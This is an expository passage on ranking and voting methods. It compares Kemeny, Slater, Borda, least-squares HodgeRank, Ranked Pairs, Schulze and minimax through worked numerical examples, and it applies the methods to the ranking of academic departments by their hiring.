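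For Condorcet's voters, the basic rule selects b, a, c. In that ranking, a has 33 votes against b above it and loses 35 votes to c below it, so its imbalance is only 2. Because b is at the top, it can only have losses below, and it has 51. At the bottom, c has 53 wins above. The total is 106, compared with 116 for b, c, a. One variant divides each pair's results by the number of times the pair met. Another counts only margins and selects b, c, a, while a third multiplies the margins by distance in the ranking and selects b, a, c again. A weakness of all these rules is that upsets can cancel out. An alternative with 30 wins above and 30 losses below adds nothing to the basic total, although 60 results contradict the ranking.

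### When distance-weighting leads back to Borda

Borda's method also gives the ranking b, a, c, because these alternatives win 69, 58 and 53 votes respectively over their paired comparisons. This agreement holds whenever all pairs have been compared equally often.

This is because, with 60 votes on each pair and distances of 1, 1 and 2 places, the distances for the votes a ranking follows and the votes it overrules always add up to 60 × 4 = 240. For the ranking b, a, c, the overruled distance is 104 and the followed distance is 136. The ranking with the smallest overruled distance therefore also has the largest difference between followed and overruled distance, which C4 measures. Raising an alternative by one position adds 1 to this difference for every vote it wins and subtracts 1 for every vote it loses. The best ranking therefore puts the alternative with the most wins minus losses first,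 as Chebotarev and Shamis prove in general. If all pairs have the same number of votes, this is the Borda order.

The argument fails when some pairs meet more often than others, because the sum of the two distances then depends on the ranking. Suppose a beat b in their only game, b beat c in all four of their games, and a and c never met. Only the ranking a, b, c contradicts no result, so C6 selects it. But b has four wins and one loss and a has only one win, so ordering by total wins, or by wins minus losses, gives b, a, c. C4 and C5 also select b, a, c, because it puts b two places above c, which doubles the credit for each of b's four wins. C6's choice seems more sensible here, since there is no evidence in the record that b is better than a.

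With equal numbers of comparisons, an exact statistical argument also supports the distance-weighted rule. Suppose the odds that a voter judges a pair correctly are 3 to 2 for neighbours in the true ranking, and each further place multiplies the odds by 3/2. The most likely true ranking is then Borda's, which has the largest followed distance. Voters would be right 60% of the time about neighbours and 69% of the time about alternatives two places apart, which are nearly the rates that overturned the Kemeny ranking in the previous section. The choice between Kemeny's rule and this one therefore depends largely on whether distant alternatives are easier to tell apart.

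### Ranking departments by whom they hire

Academic hiring offers a test on a large and very incomplete table of paired comparisons. When one department hires a graduate of another, we can treat the hire as a vote for the department that trained them. A violation then occurs when a department hires a graduate of a lower-ranked one.

del Castillo, Meyers and Chen (2018), in *A Social Network Analysis of the ORIE Faculty Hiring Network*, collected data from the web pages of 83 American departments of operations research and industrial engineering in 2016. They recorded where 1,179 faculty members had earned their doctorates. About a tenth of the departments had trained nearly half of these people. An index of hierarchy that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (a perfect ranking) was 0.56 for the top ten departments but only 0.07 for all 83, partly because so many pairs had never hired from each other.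 Even 0.07 was more than chance would produce in a random network, according to their test.

Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026), in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem*, reanalysed the data with a method that allows ties. An ordinary minimum-violation ranking must put one of any two departments above the other, so if each has hired from the other, some of those hires go up the ranking and count as violations. Their method can tie such departments, and hires between tied departments don't count as violations. It minimises the number of violations, subject to the condition that all members of a tied group have hired from one another, which prevents it from simply tying everyone. Afterwards, they also tied neighbouring departments that had no hires between them if changing their order didn't change the number of violations.

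The method is presented as an extension of Slater's rule to cases where some majorities are tied. In the hiring study, however, ten hires count ten times as much as one, so the objective is closer to Kemeny's.

The table gives some of the results. The third column is the best ranking without ties. The fourth is del Castillo and colleagues' minimum-violation ranking, which averages each department's rank over 1,000 networks made by randomly resampling the hires.

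| Department | Ties allowed | No ties | Average over resampled data | *U.S. News* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | 1 | 4 | none |
| Berkeley | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| MIT | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Texas (Austin) | 14 | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| Naval Postgraduate School | 62 | 64 | 75 | 23 |

The methods largely agree about the leading departments. When ties were allowed, Georgia Tech, which *U.S. News* put first, came joint tenth, and ten departments shared 74th place. Texas fell from 6th to 14th or 16th under methods with much the same aim, which is a reason not to read too much into one optimal ranking.

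Akbari and colleagues then divided their ranking into tiers of 13, 36 and 34 departments and compared these with three tiers that del Castillo and colleagues had found with a statistical model of the network. In the new tiers, 374 hires went down from the top tier to the other two and 44 went up, about 11% of the total. In the old tiers, 196 went down and 38 went up, or 16%. The new tiers also had higher totals on all four versions of cut imbalance, a measure that is larger when hiring between two tiers goes mostly one way. This result is weaker than it looks, because the new method chooses a ranking to have few upward hires, which gives it an advantage on cut imbalance. The statistical model was instead fitted to the overall pattern of who hires from whom.

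The data have limits too. All these rankings leave out the 165 people who worked at the university that trained them, although MIT and Stanford had the most such hires, with 20 and 10. Some hires were also decades old and reflected a department's reputation at the time.

### Objections and replies

Slater's rule counts a reversed majority of 9 to 2 the same as a reversed majority of 6 to 5. Nurmi gives an example with 11 people, in which x beats y and y beats z by 9 to 2, while z beats x by 6 to 5. Three rankings tie under Slater's rule because each reverses one majority, though two of them reverse a 9 to 2 majority. If we count overruled votes instead, the ranking x, y, z wins because it overrules only 10, while the next best overrules 16. Nurmi argues that this count may be closer to Slater's original idea, which compared rankings with each person's own choices.

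Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, make a similar complaint about experiments that ask one person the same question several times. If someone answers correctly 80% of the time, a unanimous answer in three trials is 64 times as likely to be right as wrong. A two-to-one split favours the majority answer by only 4 to 1, a difference that Slater's rule ignores.

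The best reply is that Slater designed the method of counting reversals for one judgement per pair. Counting reversals can also be reasonable when the margins mainly show how often two contestants met. For ratio judgements, *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that, for the matrices it considers, some set of weights without ties both reverses the fewest judgements and is efficient. A set is efficient if no other set fits every ratio at least as well and some ratio better. Minimising reversals therefore doesn't have to conflict with fitting the sizes of the ratios.

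But even with one result per pair, Slater's rule can be erratic. Nurmi reports a seven-player example by Stob in which one player, B, has three wins and three losses. There are two Slater rankings, each reversing four results, and B is first in one and last in the other. The distance-weighted rule avoids this. A ranking with B second reverses five results, but the total distance is 17 places, compared with 19 for either Slater ranking. A defender of Slater's rule can answer that this ranking contradicts one more result. I find that answer weak, because Slater's rule leaves it unclear whether an average player is the best or the worst, but counting reversals at least requires no assumption about how strength varies with rank.

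Distance-weighting also has problems when data are sparse. The Naval Postgraduate School had hired repeatedly from the leading departments but placed few graduates of its own. Ranking such a department near the bottom creates almost no violations, because nearly all its recorded hires then come from departments ranked above it. The school came 75th of 83 when del Castillo and colleagues counted violations and last when they multiplied each violation by distance. They argue that a department able to hire from the top should rank above one that can neither hire from the top nor place graduates there.

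Their remedy keeps the number of violations as the first criterion and adds a second that penalises hires that go a long way down the ranking. This lifted the school to 50th. Unlike the first criterion, however, the second ignores the direction of hires. It adds the distances of upward and downward hires together, so it pulls departments with many hires between them closer together in the ranking.

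A ranking built from hires can also exaggerate the hierarchy in them. Orland and Padubrin (2022), in *Is there a gender hiring gap in academic economics?*, found that economists in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had moved down an average of 22.6 places in the network ranking from the institution that trained them to the one that employed them. The average fall was only 1.5 and 2.1 places in two published rankings. One possible explanation they give is that the network algorithm is designed to make this fall as large as possible. Comparing the observed hierarchy with those in random networks, as del Castillo and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem by showing how much hierarchy would appear by chance.

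## The case for scoring alternatives instead of searching over rankings

Most of the optimisation rules described so far require a search through n! rankings. C4, which rewards followed votes and penalises overruled ones by distance, does not, because its best ranking always orders the alternatives by wins minus losses. This suggests scoring each alternative and ranking them by score instead.

### Why C4 needs no search

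Let p_i be the position of alternative i in a ranking, with higher numbers for better positions, and let t_i be its wins minus its losses. Chebotarev and Shamis prove the result by rearranging the C4 total:

sum over all i and j of r_ij × (p_i − p_j) = sum over all i of p_i × t_i.

On the left, p_i is added once for every vote that i wins and subtracted once for every vote that it loses, so its terms sum to p_i × t_i. Suppose a ranking places i below j although t_i is larger than t_j. Swapping the two raises the total by (p_j − p_i) × (t_i − t_j), which is positive, so the ranking was not the best one. If t_i and t_j are equal, the swap leaves the total the same, and either order will do.

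Among Condorcet's 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10. Wins minus losses are 18 for b, −4 for a and −14 for c. If we multiply these scores by positions 2, 0 and −2 and add the results, the ranking b, a, c totals 2 × 18 + 2 × 14 = 64, while Kemeny's ranking, b, c, a, totals 44.

The proof also works when comparisons are missing. The related functions C5 and C6, which count only the followed or only the overruled votes, have no such shortcut in general.

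### Splitting the margins into two parts

C4 and Kemeny's rule treat cycles differently. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by the same margin. In any ranking, going from a to b to c and back to a takes us down as many places as up, so C4 gives every ranking a total of zero. Kemeny's rule scores the three rankings that agree with two of the majorities above the three that agree with only one.

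Every table of margins can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a cyclic part and an acyclic part. In the cyclic part, each alternative's margins add up to zero. In the acyclic part, every margin is the difference between the two alternatives' scores, so the margin of i over k equals the margin of i over j plus that of j over k.

If every pair has a margin, the score of i is t_i/n, so the acyclic margin of i over j is (t_i − t_j)/n. The values of t sum to zero, so adding this margin over all j gives t_i, the total of i's original margins. The remaining margins of each alternative therefore sum to zero, which means they consist entirely of loops. Any alternative with an arrow coming in also has one going out, so a path along the arrows eventually returns to an alternative it has already visited. We can subtract that loop and repeat until nothing is left.

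With three alternatives, the cyclic part is the average of the three margins around the loop. For Condorcet's voters this is (6 + 24 + 10)/3 = 40/3.

| Comparison | Margin | Cyclic part | Acyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 6 | 40/3 | −22/3 |
| b over c | 24 | 40/3 | 32/3 |
| c over a | 10 | 40/3 | −10/3 |

In the acyclic part, b beats a by 22/3, a beats c by 10/3, and b beats c by the sum of these, 32/3. This gives the Borda order b, a, c.

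Kemeny's rule picks b, c, a over b, a, c because of the cyclic part. A ranking's total is the sum of the margins it follows minus the sum of those it reverses. The acyclic part contributes 64/3 to the total for b, a, c and 44/3 to the total for b, c, a. The cyclic part subtracts 40/3 from the first and adds 40/3 to the second, so the totals are 8 and 28.

*The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) explains the split by analogy with an electrical circuit, in which the candidates are junctions and net preference flows between them like current. Young had already used the split in 1974 to characterise Borda's rule. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses it to reduce the question of which alternatives belong in the bottom tier to a question about Borda scores.

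### Is the cyclic part noise?

Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, argues that the cyclic part is an error to be removed. In one of his examples, 33 voters rank three alternatives, here called x, y and z:

| Ranking | All voters | Balanced group | Remaining voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x, z, y | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| z, x, y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z, y, x | 5 | 5 | 0 |
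| y, z, x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| y, x, z | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Over all 33 voters, y beats x by 17 to 16 and z by 18 to 15, so y is the Condorcet winner. But x has the highest Borda score, largely because it beats z by 25 to 8. The balanced group of 15 voters places each alternative first, second and third equally often. Saari considers their ballots a complete tie, which should not affect the result. Without them, x beats y by 11 to 7 and z by 15 to 3, and wins by both methods. Including the 15 voters therefore changes the Condorcet winner from x to y.

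Saari also proves that any linear method of removing the cyclic part is equivalent to Borda's rule. This settles which rule to use once we have decided to discard the cyclic part, but doesn't justify discarding it.

*Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* disputes that the balanced group is neutral. Its members place the alternatives symmetrically, but they prefer y to x, x to z, and z to y, each by 10 to 5. Removing them therefore takes twice as many votes from one side of each comparison as from the other. Someone who thinks a ranking should reflect the support for each pairwise opinion has no reason to call this neutral. The paper concludes that each method is reasonable given its own purpose and that neither can be used to refute the other.

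The symmetry argument is stronger for choosing a winner than for choosing a ranking. A rule that treats all alternatives alike must declare x, y and z joint winners in the balanced group. If it also satisfies reinforcement, adding this group to any other electorate cannot change the winner. But when the outcome is a ranking, treating the alternatives alike doesn't require all six rankings to tie. Kemeny's rule also treats the alternatives alike, but it ties only the three rankings that the group's members submitted. Saari's complete tie is therefore an extra assumption for rankings.

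Calling the cyclic part an error is also odd because it can appear when everyone agrees. If all 60 voters rank a, b, c, every pair has a margin of 60. Differences between scores cannot reproduce these margins, since the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The cyclic part is 20 on each arrow of the loop from a to b to c to a, even though there is no majority cycle. It arises because a vote counts the same however far apart the alternatives are in the voter's ranking. Discarding it does no harm here, because the order stays the same.

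What counts as cyclic also depends on which alternatives are in the table. In an example adapted from Saari, a beats b by 22, b beats c by 22, c beats d by 30 and d beats a by 22, while c beats a and b beats d by 4 each. Borda's rule, which ranks alternatives by wins minus losses, gives the order c, b, a, d. Deleting the last-placed d reverses the order of the others to a, b, c. Saari attributes the reversal to the cyclic part, because deleting d breaks the loop through all four alternatives and leaves a chain that favours a. Yet Borda's rule is the recommended remedy for cycles. Kemeny's rule avoids this problem, because if a better order of the remaining alternatives existed, placing d below it would have given a better ranking from the start.

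The best treatment of cycles may depend on where the comparisons come from. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) argue that voting is special because people decide the comparisons, so it is advisable to respect majorities. In sport, a cycle may reflect a lasting difference in styles of play and so help to predict the next match. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, report that modelling cyclic patterns improves both ranking and prediction, including in betting, which suggests that the cycles are not only noise.

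Discarding the cyclic part is easier to justify when we have reason to believe that each alternative has a single underlying value and that the comparisons measure differences in value with some error. This is plausible for repeated measurements of weight or price. For votes, it assumes much of what is in dispute. Discarding the cyclic part also discards most of the independent numbers in a large table. Ten alternatives have 45 margins, but only 9 independent numbers determine the acyclic part, which leaves 36 for the cyclic part.

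A scoring method can guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first. Borda's rule does not guarantee this, but *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem* (2026) proves that a recursive version of it does.

### From plurality to Kemeny in one family

Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule can also come from the same objective. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) defines the (j,k)-Kemeny rules, in which each ballot sorts the alternatives into j tied classes and the outcome sorts them into k. The margins are as before, except that a ballot that ties x and y counts for neither. For each possible outcome, we add the margins of x over y for all pairs in which the outcome places x higher. The outcome with the largest total wins.

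| Ballots | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One alternative above the rest | One winner above the rest | Plurality |
| Two classes | One winner above the rest | Approval voting |
| Full ranking | One winner above the rest | Borda |
| Two classes | Two classes | Mean rule |
| Full ranking | Two classes | Borda mean rule |
| Three classes | Three classes | (3,3)-Kemeny |
| Full ranking | Full ranking | Kemeny |

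In approval voting, voters approve as many alternatives as they like, and the one with the most approvals wins. The mean rule divides the alternatives into those with more approvals than average and those with fewer, and the Borda mean rule does the same with Borda scores. Zwicker suggests the (3,3) rule, which was new, for a subcommittee that sorts job applicants into those the full committee should consider, those to reject, and a middle group to keep in reserve.

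Borda's rule maximises the same objective over outcomes that place one alternative above all the others and tie the rest. If x is on top, the total is the sum of x's margins, which is its wins minus its losses. In Saari's example, this is 16 for x, 4 for y and −20 for z, so x wins. If the outcome must be a full ranking, the objective selects y, x, z, because this agrees with all three majorities. The best single winner, x, is therefore not at the top of the best ranking.

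The difference comes from cycles. When an outcome has only two classes, any loop of alternatives moves down a class as often as it moves up, so the cyclic part adds zero to every outcome. With three classes, a loop can go down in two single steps and return in one, so the cyclic part can add a nonzero amount.

Two-class ballots, which mark each alternative as approved (1) or not (0), produce a table of margins with no cyclic part. Each ballot's margin between two alternatives is the difference between their approvals, so adding up the ballots gives the difference between their total approvals. Zwicker traces the difficulty of computing the harder rules to the cyclic part.

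The classification depends on giving tied pairs no weight. The median procedure, a better-known generalisation of Kemeny's rule, measures the distance between ballots and outcomes and treats ties differently. It also gives Borda's and Kemeny's rules in the corresponding cases, but not approval voting when ballots have two classes and the outcome is a single winner.

### Fitting scores by least squares

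Borda's scores are easy to compute if every pair has been compared equally often. They are less convincing when some pairs have met many times and others never. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, extend them to such data with a method now known as HodgeRank. It chooses scores s_i that minimise

sum over compared pairs of m_ij × (s_i − s_j − y_ij)²,

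where m_ij is the number of comparisons and y_ij is the average advantage of i over j in those comparisons. Pairs that never met do not enter the sum. With complete and equally frequent comparisons, the solution gives the Borda order.

Suppose again that a beat b in their only game, b beat c in all four of their games, and a and c never met. If each win counts as 1 and each loss as −1, the scores 1, 0 and −1 for a, b and c fit every result exactly. Least squares therefore ranks a first, whereas ordering by wins minus losses put b first because b had played more games.

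Chebotarev and Shamis derived scores in a similar way. They first looked for the ranking whose evenly spaced positions, multiplied by a constant, fitted the results with the smallest squared error. When they allowed the positions to be any real numbers with the same sum and sum of squares, the solution became proportional to the generalised row sums, a type of score designed for incomplete comparisons.

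The errors left after a least-squares fit, called the residual, are the cyclic part of the data. Jiang and colleagues divide the residual's sum of squares by that of the data to get a cyclicity ratio, which is zero if scores explain every comparison and one if they explain nothing. The logarithms of exchange rates between seven currencies gave a residual of essentially zero, because no sequence of trades between them made a profit. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the ratio is 0.75.

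A ratio this high is a reason to be wary of the order b, a, c. Jiang and colleagues use the same mathematics as Saari but disagree with him about cycles. They write that the cyclic part is not always noise, and that when it is large, there is no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles.

The residual from the least-squares fit has two parts: curl, which is inconsistency around triangles of compared alternatives, and a harmonic part, which appears only around longer loops. For example, suppose four players meet only in a ring, and each beats the next by the same amount. No three of them have all played each other, so there are no triangles to check. The least-squares scores are all equal, and the entire result is harmonic.

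Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl and a small harmonic part mean the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not between neighbours. People might disagree in cycles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, for instance, and still agree that caviar is better than all of them. This interpretation doesn't work when every pair has been compared, because every loop is then a sum of triangles and the harmonic part is zero even if a cycle runs between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

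They tested the method on six films from a Netflix dataset. Average ratings had drifted over 74 months, so they compared only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. Counting which film got the higher rating gave a cyclicity ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.77 for average differences in stars. (They also report 1.15 for a version based on ratios of ratings, which cannot be right under their definition, since setting all scores to zero would leave a residual no larger than the data.)

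The authors prefer the first version for its low cyclicity ratio. It disagreed with a ranking compiled from film reviews on three of the 15 pairs, while simple averages disagreed on four. But the version based on differences in stars disagreed on only two, despite its higher ratio, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee a ranking closer to an outside standard. Six films are too few to decide between the methods.

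When the data are votes, the ratio should also be compared with a suitable baseline. If everyone ranked six films identically and all pairs were compared equally often, the ratio would already be 0.22, for the same reason that 60 unanimous voters produce a cyclic part. A value of 0.30 is therefore less alarming than it would be if the baseline were zero.

Looking at particular triangles was more useful. *Witness* and *October Sky* had almost equal scores, and in two triangles containing both films the average cyclic flow was about four times the difference between their scores. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the order of these two films should not be trusted.

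When the data record only who won, HodgeRank and Kemeny's rule minimise the same squared error over different sets of fitted values. Each vote is 1 or −1, depending on which alternative won, and a ranking gives each pair the value 1 or −1 in the same way. The squared error is 0 for a vote that the ranking follows and 4 for one that it overrules, so minimising the total gives Kemeny's ranking. HodgeRank allows the fitted values to be any differences between scores, so for n alternatives it solves a system of n linear equations instead of searching over n! rankings.

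The two methods also require different kinds of consistency. Jiang and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule makes the smallest total change to the margins that leaves no majority against the ranking. For Condorcet's voters, this means reducing the margin of a over b from 6 to 0. Least squares changes all three margins by 40/3, because it requires the margins to add up in size as well as agree in direction.

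The Kemeny and Borda rankings can differ only within limits. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem of Saari and Merlin from 2000 that the alternative Kemeny's rule puts first always has a higher Borda score than the one it puts last. Likewise, Kemeny's rule always places the Borda winner above the Borda loser. The two rankings can otherwise differ in any way. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) explains the limit for majorities that form a ranking. A cyclic part large enough to reverse the order of the Borda winner and the Borda loser would also reverse other pairs, so the majorities would form a cycle instead.

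## How optimised rankings compare with classical voting rules

The alternative that Kemeny's rule ranks last can never be the sole Borda winner, but it can win under minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method. These three rules use the same table of margins as Kemeny's rule, but they only compare margins with each other, whereas Kemeny's rule adds them up.

### Three rules that do not add margins

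Suppose 24 voters rank four alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | x, y, p, q |
| 3 | x, y, q, p |
| 4 | y, p, q, x |
| 3 | y, q, p, x |
| 3 | p, q, x, y |
| 5 | q, p, x, y |

Here x beats y by 17 to 7, a margin of 10. Alternative y beats both p and q by 16 to 8, a margin of 8 in each case. Both p and q beat x by 15 to 9, a margin of 6, and p beats q by 13 to 11, a margin of 2. No alternative is a Condorcet winner, because each loses to at least one other.

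Minimax, which goes back to Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977), elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are 6 for x, 8 for p, 8 for q and 10 for y, so x wins.

Nicolaus Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs in 1987. It goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept:

1. Keep x over y (10).
2. Keep y over p and y over q (8 each).
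3. Discard p over x and q over x (6 each), because x is already above y, and y above p and q.
4. Keep p over q (2).

The result is the ranking x, y, p, q.

Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the software project Debian. The method compares alternatives through chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, so the chain from x to y to p has strength 8, the smaller of 10 and 8. For each ordered pair we find the strongest chain from one alternative to the other:

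| From | To x | To y | To p | To q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| y | 6 | – | 8 | 8 |
| p | 6 | 6 | – | 6 |
| q | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |

One alternative ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The strongest chains from x to the other alternatives have strengths of 10, 8 and 8, and the strongest chains back to x all have strength 6, so x wins. Alternative y comes second, and p and q tie.

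### Why x can be first or last

| Rule | Result for the 24 voters |
|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs | x, y, p, q |
| Schulze | x, y, then p and q tied |
| Minimax | x, then p and q tied, then y |
| Kemeny | y, p, q, x |
| Slater | y, p, q, x |
| Borda | y, p, x, q |
| Copeland | y and p tied, then x and q tied |

Kemeny's ranking reverses only the largest majority, x over y, at a cost of 10. Any ranking that keeps x above y has to put p either below x, which costs 6, or above y, which costs 8. The same is true of q, so keeping x above y costs at least 6 + 6 = 12. Slater's rule gives the same result because it minimises the number of reversals, and one is fewer than two. Ranked Pairs keeps x above y because it compares each majority of 6 with the majority of 10 separately instead of adding the two together.

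These three rules can be placed on one scale by setting the penalty for reversing a majority to its margin raised to some power. A power of 0 gives Slater's rule and a power of 1 gives Kemeny's. At a high enough power, each margin outweighs all the smaller ones combined, and if all margins differ, the ranking with the lowest total penalty is the Ranked Pairs ranking. Ranked Pairs reverses a majority only when the larger majorities it has kept require it, so any ranking that follows the same larger majorities must reverse that one too. Squaring the margins is enough in the example, where the penalty is 100 for reversing x over y and 36 + 36 = 72 for reversing the other two majorities.

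The choice between Kemeny's method and Ranked Pairs depends on how many small majorities should be able to outweigh a large one. The maximum likelihood argument supports adding margins, but it justifies little confidence in the result here, because Kemeny's ranking overrules only two fewer votes than the Ranked Pairs ranking. If voters judge each pair correctly 60% of the time, the ballots are 2.25 times as probable under Kemeny's ranking as under the Ranked Pairs ranking, and this modest ratio is enough to move x from first place to last.

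### What it means to use only margins

All seven rules depend only on the margins. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) examine what could justify this. They prove that, when every voter ranks all alternatives without ties, a rule depends only on the margins if and only if it satisfies two conditions. First, if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result is the same whichever of them swaps the two. Second, adding two exactly opposite ballots does not change the result.

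Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, violates the first condition because the same change of opinion can affect the result in one case and not in another. In one example, 37% of voters rank a Democrat D first, then a moderate Republican M, then a more extreme Republican R. Another 3% rank D, R, M, while 32% rank R, M, D and 28% rank M, R, D. M goes out first and R wins. If the 3% of voters with D, R, M swap R and M, R still wins. If the same number of voters with R, M, D make that swap instead, R goes out first and M wins.

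The second condition is easier to dispute. Two opposite ballots might be a reason to favour candidates both voters rank in the middle over those whom one voter loves and the other hates. Ding and colleagues concede this and claim only that, on one reasonable view, opposite ballots cancel out.

### Condorcet winners and groups of winners

The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to put a Condorcet winner first. Borda's rule fails it in Saari's 33-voter example, while the other six rules satisfy it. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so minimax elects it, and it has the highest possible Copeland score. Under Kemeny's and Slater's rules, moving the Condorcet winner to the top of any ranking only changes pairs that were ordered against the majority.

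When there is no Condorcet winner, there may be a group whose members all beat everyone outside it. The extended Condorcet criterion requires the whole group to rank above the rest. Kemeny's rule satisfies this criterion by the same argument as for a single winner. Moving the group to the top, while keeping the order within the group and among the rest, makes every pair whose order changes agree with its majority. Copeland's rule also satisfies the criterion, because each member of the group has more wins and fewer losses than anyone outside it.

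Minimax can elect an alternative that loses every comparison. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by 8, and each of them beats d by 2. The worst defeat is 8 for a, b and c but only 2 for d, so minimax elects d. If every voter reverses their ballot, d beats all the others and minimax elects it again. Schulze lists both problems among the reasons many theorists turned against minimax, which had long been popular.

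When some pairs are tied, the strong Condorcet criterion requires more than the extended one. It says that if u beats v, and no chain of majority victories leads from v back to u, then u must be ranked above v. Kawashima and Sukegawa illustrate this with five alternatives, where a beats all the others; b, c and d each beat e; b beats c; and d ties with both b and c. The extended criterion puts a first and e last but leaves the order of b and c open, because it treats a tie as an arrow in both directions. The strong criterion also puts b above c.

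Every optimal solution of the linear ordering problem meets all three criteria, whatever the weights, so Kemeny's and Slater's rules meet them too. The proof starts from any ranking and changes it to follow each majority for x over y unless a chain of majorities leads from y back to x. Alternatives that lie on a common cycle keep their order. These changes cannot create a cycle, because the cycle would itself supply such a chain. No pair adds more to the total weight of overruled majorities than before, and each corrected pair adds less.

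When the strong criterion requires u to rank above v, every chain of pairs from v back to u has a link with a margin of zero or less. The Schulze method therefore satisfies the criterion. Ranked Pairs also satisfies it if it leaves tied pairs until last, because it discards u over v only when pairs it has already accepted form a chain from v back to u. Copeland's rule does not satisfy it. If u beats v, v beats three others and all other pairs tie, u scores 1 and v scores 3 − 1 = 2, so v ranks above u.

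### Removing an alternative

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the order of two alternatives to depend only on how voters rank those two. None of the seven rules satisfies it. With three alternatives x, y and p, each rule ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and all voters put p last. Independence would then require x to be above y whenever a majority prefers x to y, wherever voters put p. The same applies to the other two pairs, so when the three majority preferences form a cycle, the ranking would have to agree with all of them, which is impossible.

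A weaker, local version requires only that removing the alternative in first or last place leaves the order of the others unchanged. Kemeny's rule satisfies it, for the reason given in the previous section, and so do Slater's rule and Ranked Pairs. Under Ranked Pairs, the last-placed alternative has no kept majorities over others, so no chain through it can have caused another majority to be discarded. The same is true of the first-placed alternative, because no kept majorities go against it.

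The others fail:

- **Minimax** ranks y last in the 24-voter example, but if x, the winner, withdraws, y beats both remaining alternatives and comes first.
- **Copeland's rule** puts x below y and p, but ties all three if q, which shares last place, withdraws.
- **Borda's rule** reversed the order of three alternatives in the previous section when the last-placed one disappeared.
- **The Schulze method** needs a small change to the example. If q beats x by only 4, and q beats p by 2 instead of losing to it, the method gives x, y, p, q. The chain from p through x and y to q has strength 6, and the strongest chain back has strength 4. Removing x breaks both chains, and the order becomes y, q, p.

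This local property is useful to a hiring committee because the list remains valid if the top applicant takes another job. But the order of the remaining applicants can change if someone in the middle withdraws. If q, in third place, leaves Kemeny's ranking y, p, q, x, the remaining majorities are x over y by 10, y over p by 8 and p over x by 6. Kemeny's method now reverses the smallest of these, p over x, so the ranking becomes x, y, p.

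### Adding a near-copy

In the same example, Kemeny's rule ranks x first when only x, y and p are on the ballot, but last when q is added. All 24 voters rank p and q next to each other, so p and q are clones. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not affect the chances of alternatives that are not its clones.

Kemeny's rule fails because it counts the majority against x twice, once for p and once for q. Borda's rule changes its winner from x to y for the same reason. Slater's and Copeland's rules tie x, y and p for first in the three-way contest, but x is no longer among the winners when q enters.

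The Schulze method is independent of clones. If a chain between two alternatives outside the clone group enters the group at p and leaves it from q, it could leave directly from p without becoming weaker, because p and q have the same margins against everyone outside. Adding clones therefore creates no stronger chain between outside alternatives. Ranked Pairs is also independent of clones by a similar argument, apart from complications when margins are equal.

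Under minimax, x wins the three-way contest, but replacing x with four clones can make p win. If six voters rank the clones 1, 2, 3, 4, another six rank them 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on, each clone loses to another by 18 to 6, a margin of 12. The worst defeat for p is by a margin of 8, so p wins.

Under Kemeny's rule, adding an alternative q that voters always rank next to p can change whether x or y wins. How serious this is depends on what the alternatives are. If p and q are politicians from the same party, adding q should not decide between x and y, and parties could exploit the effect. If they are chess players who have each beaten x, the second victory is further evidence against x, so counting it seems right. The maximum likelihood argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that judgements on different pairs are independent, which is plausible for the chess players but not for ballots that always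 rank p and q next to each other.

### More support and more voters

Monotonicity requires that a winner still wins if some voters move it up and change nothing else. All seven rules satisfy it. Under Kemeny's rule, moving the winner up helps rankings with the winner on top at least as much as any others, and Slater's rule works the same way. The other five rules depend only on margins, and any margins that change do so in the winner's favour. Instant-runoff voting violates monotonicity. R wins in the example with D, M and R. Suppose 13% of voters then switch from D, M, R to R, D, M. R now has 45% of first places, but D falls to 27% and goes out before M, who then beats R by 52% to 48%.

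Participation is harder to satisfy. It requires that voters never get a worse winner by casting an honest ballot than by not voting. Suppose three more voters join the original 24, all with the ranking y, x, p, q. The margin of x over y falls from 10 to 7, and the margins of p and q over x fall from 6 to 3. The ranking x, y, p, q now contradicts margins totalling 3 + 3 = 6, while y, p, q, x contradicts a margin of 7. Kemeny's ranking therefore changes from y, p, q, x to x, y, p, q, and y loses because three voters who ranked it first took part.

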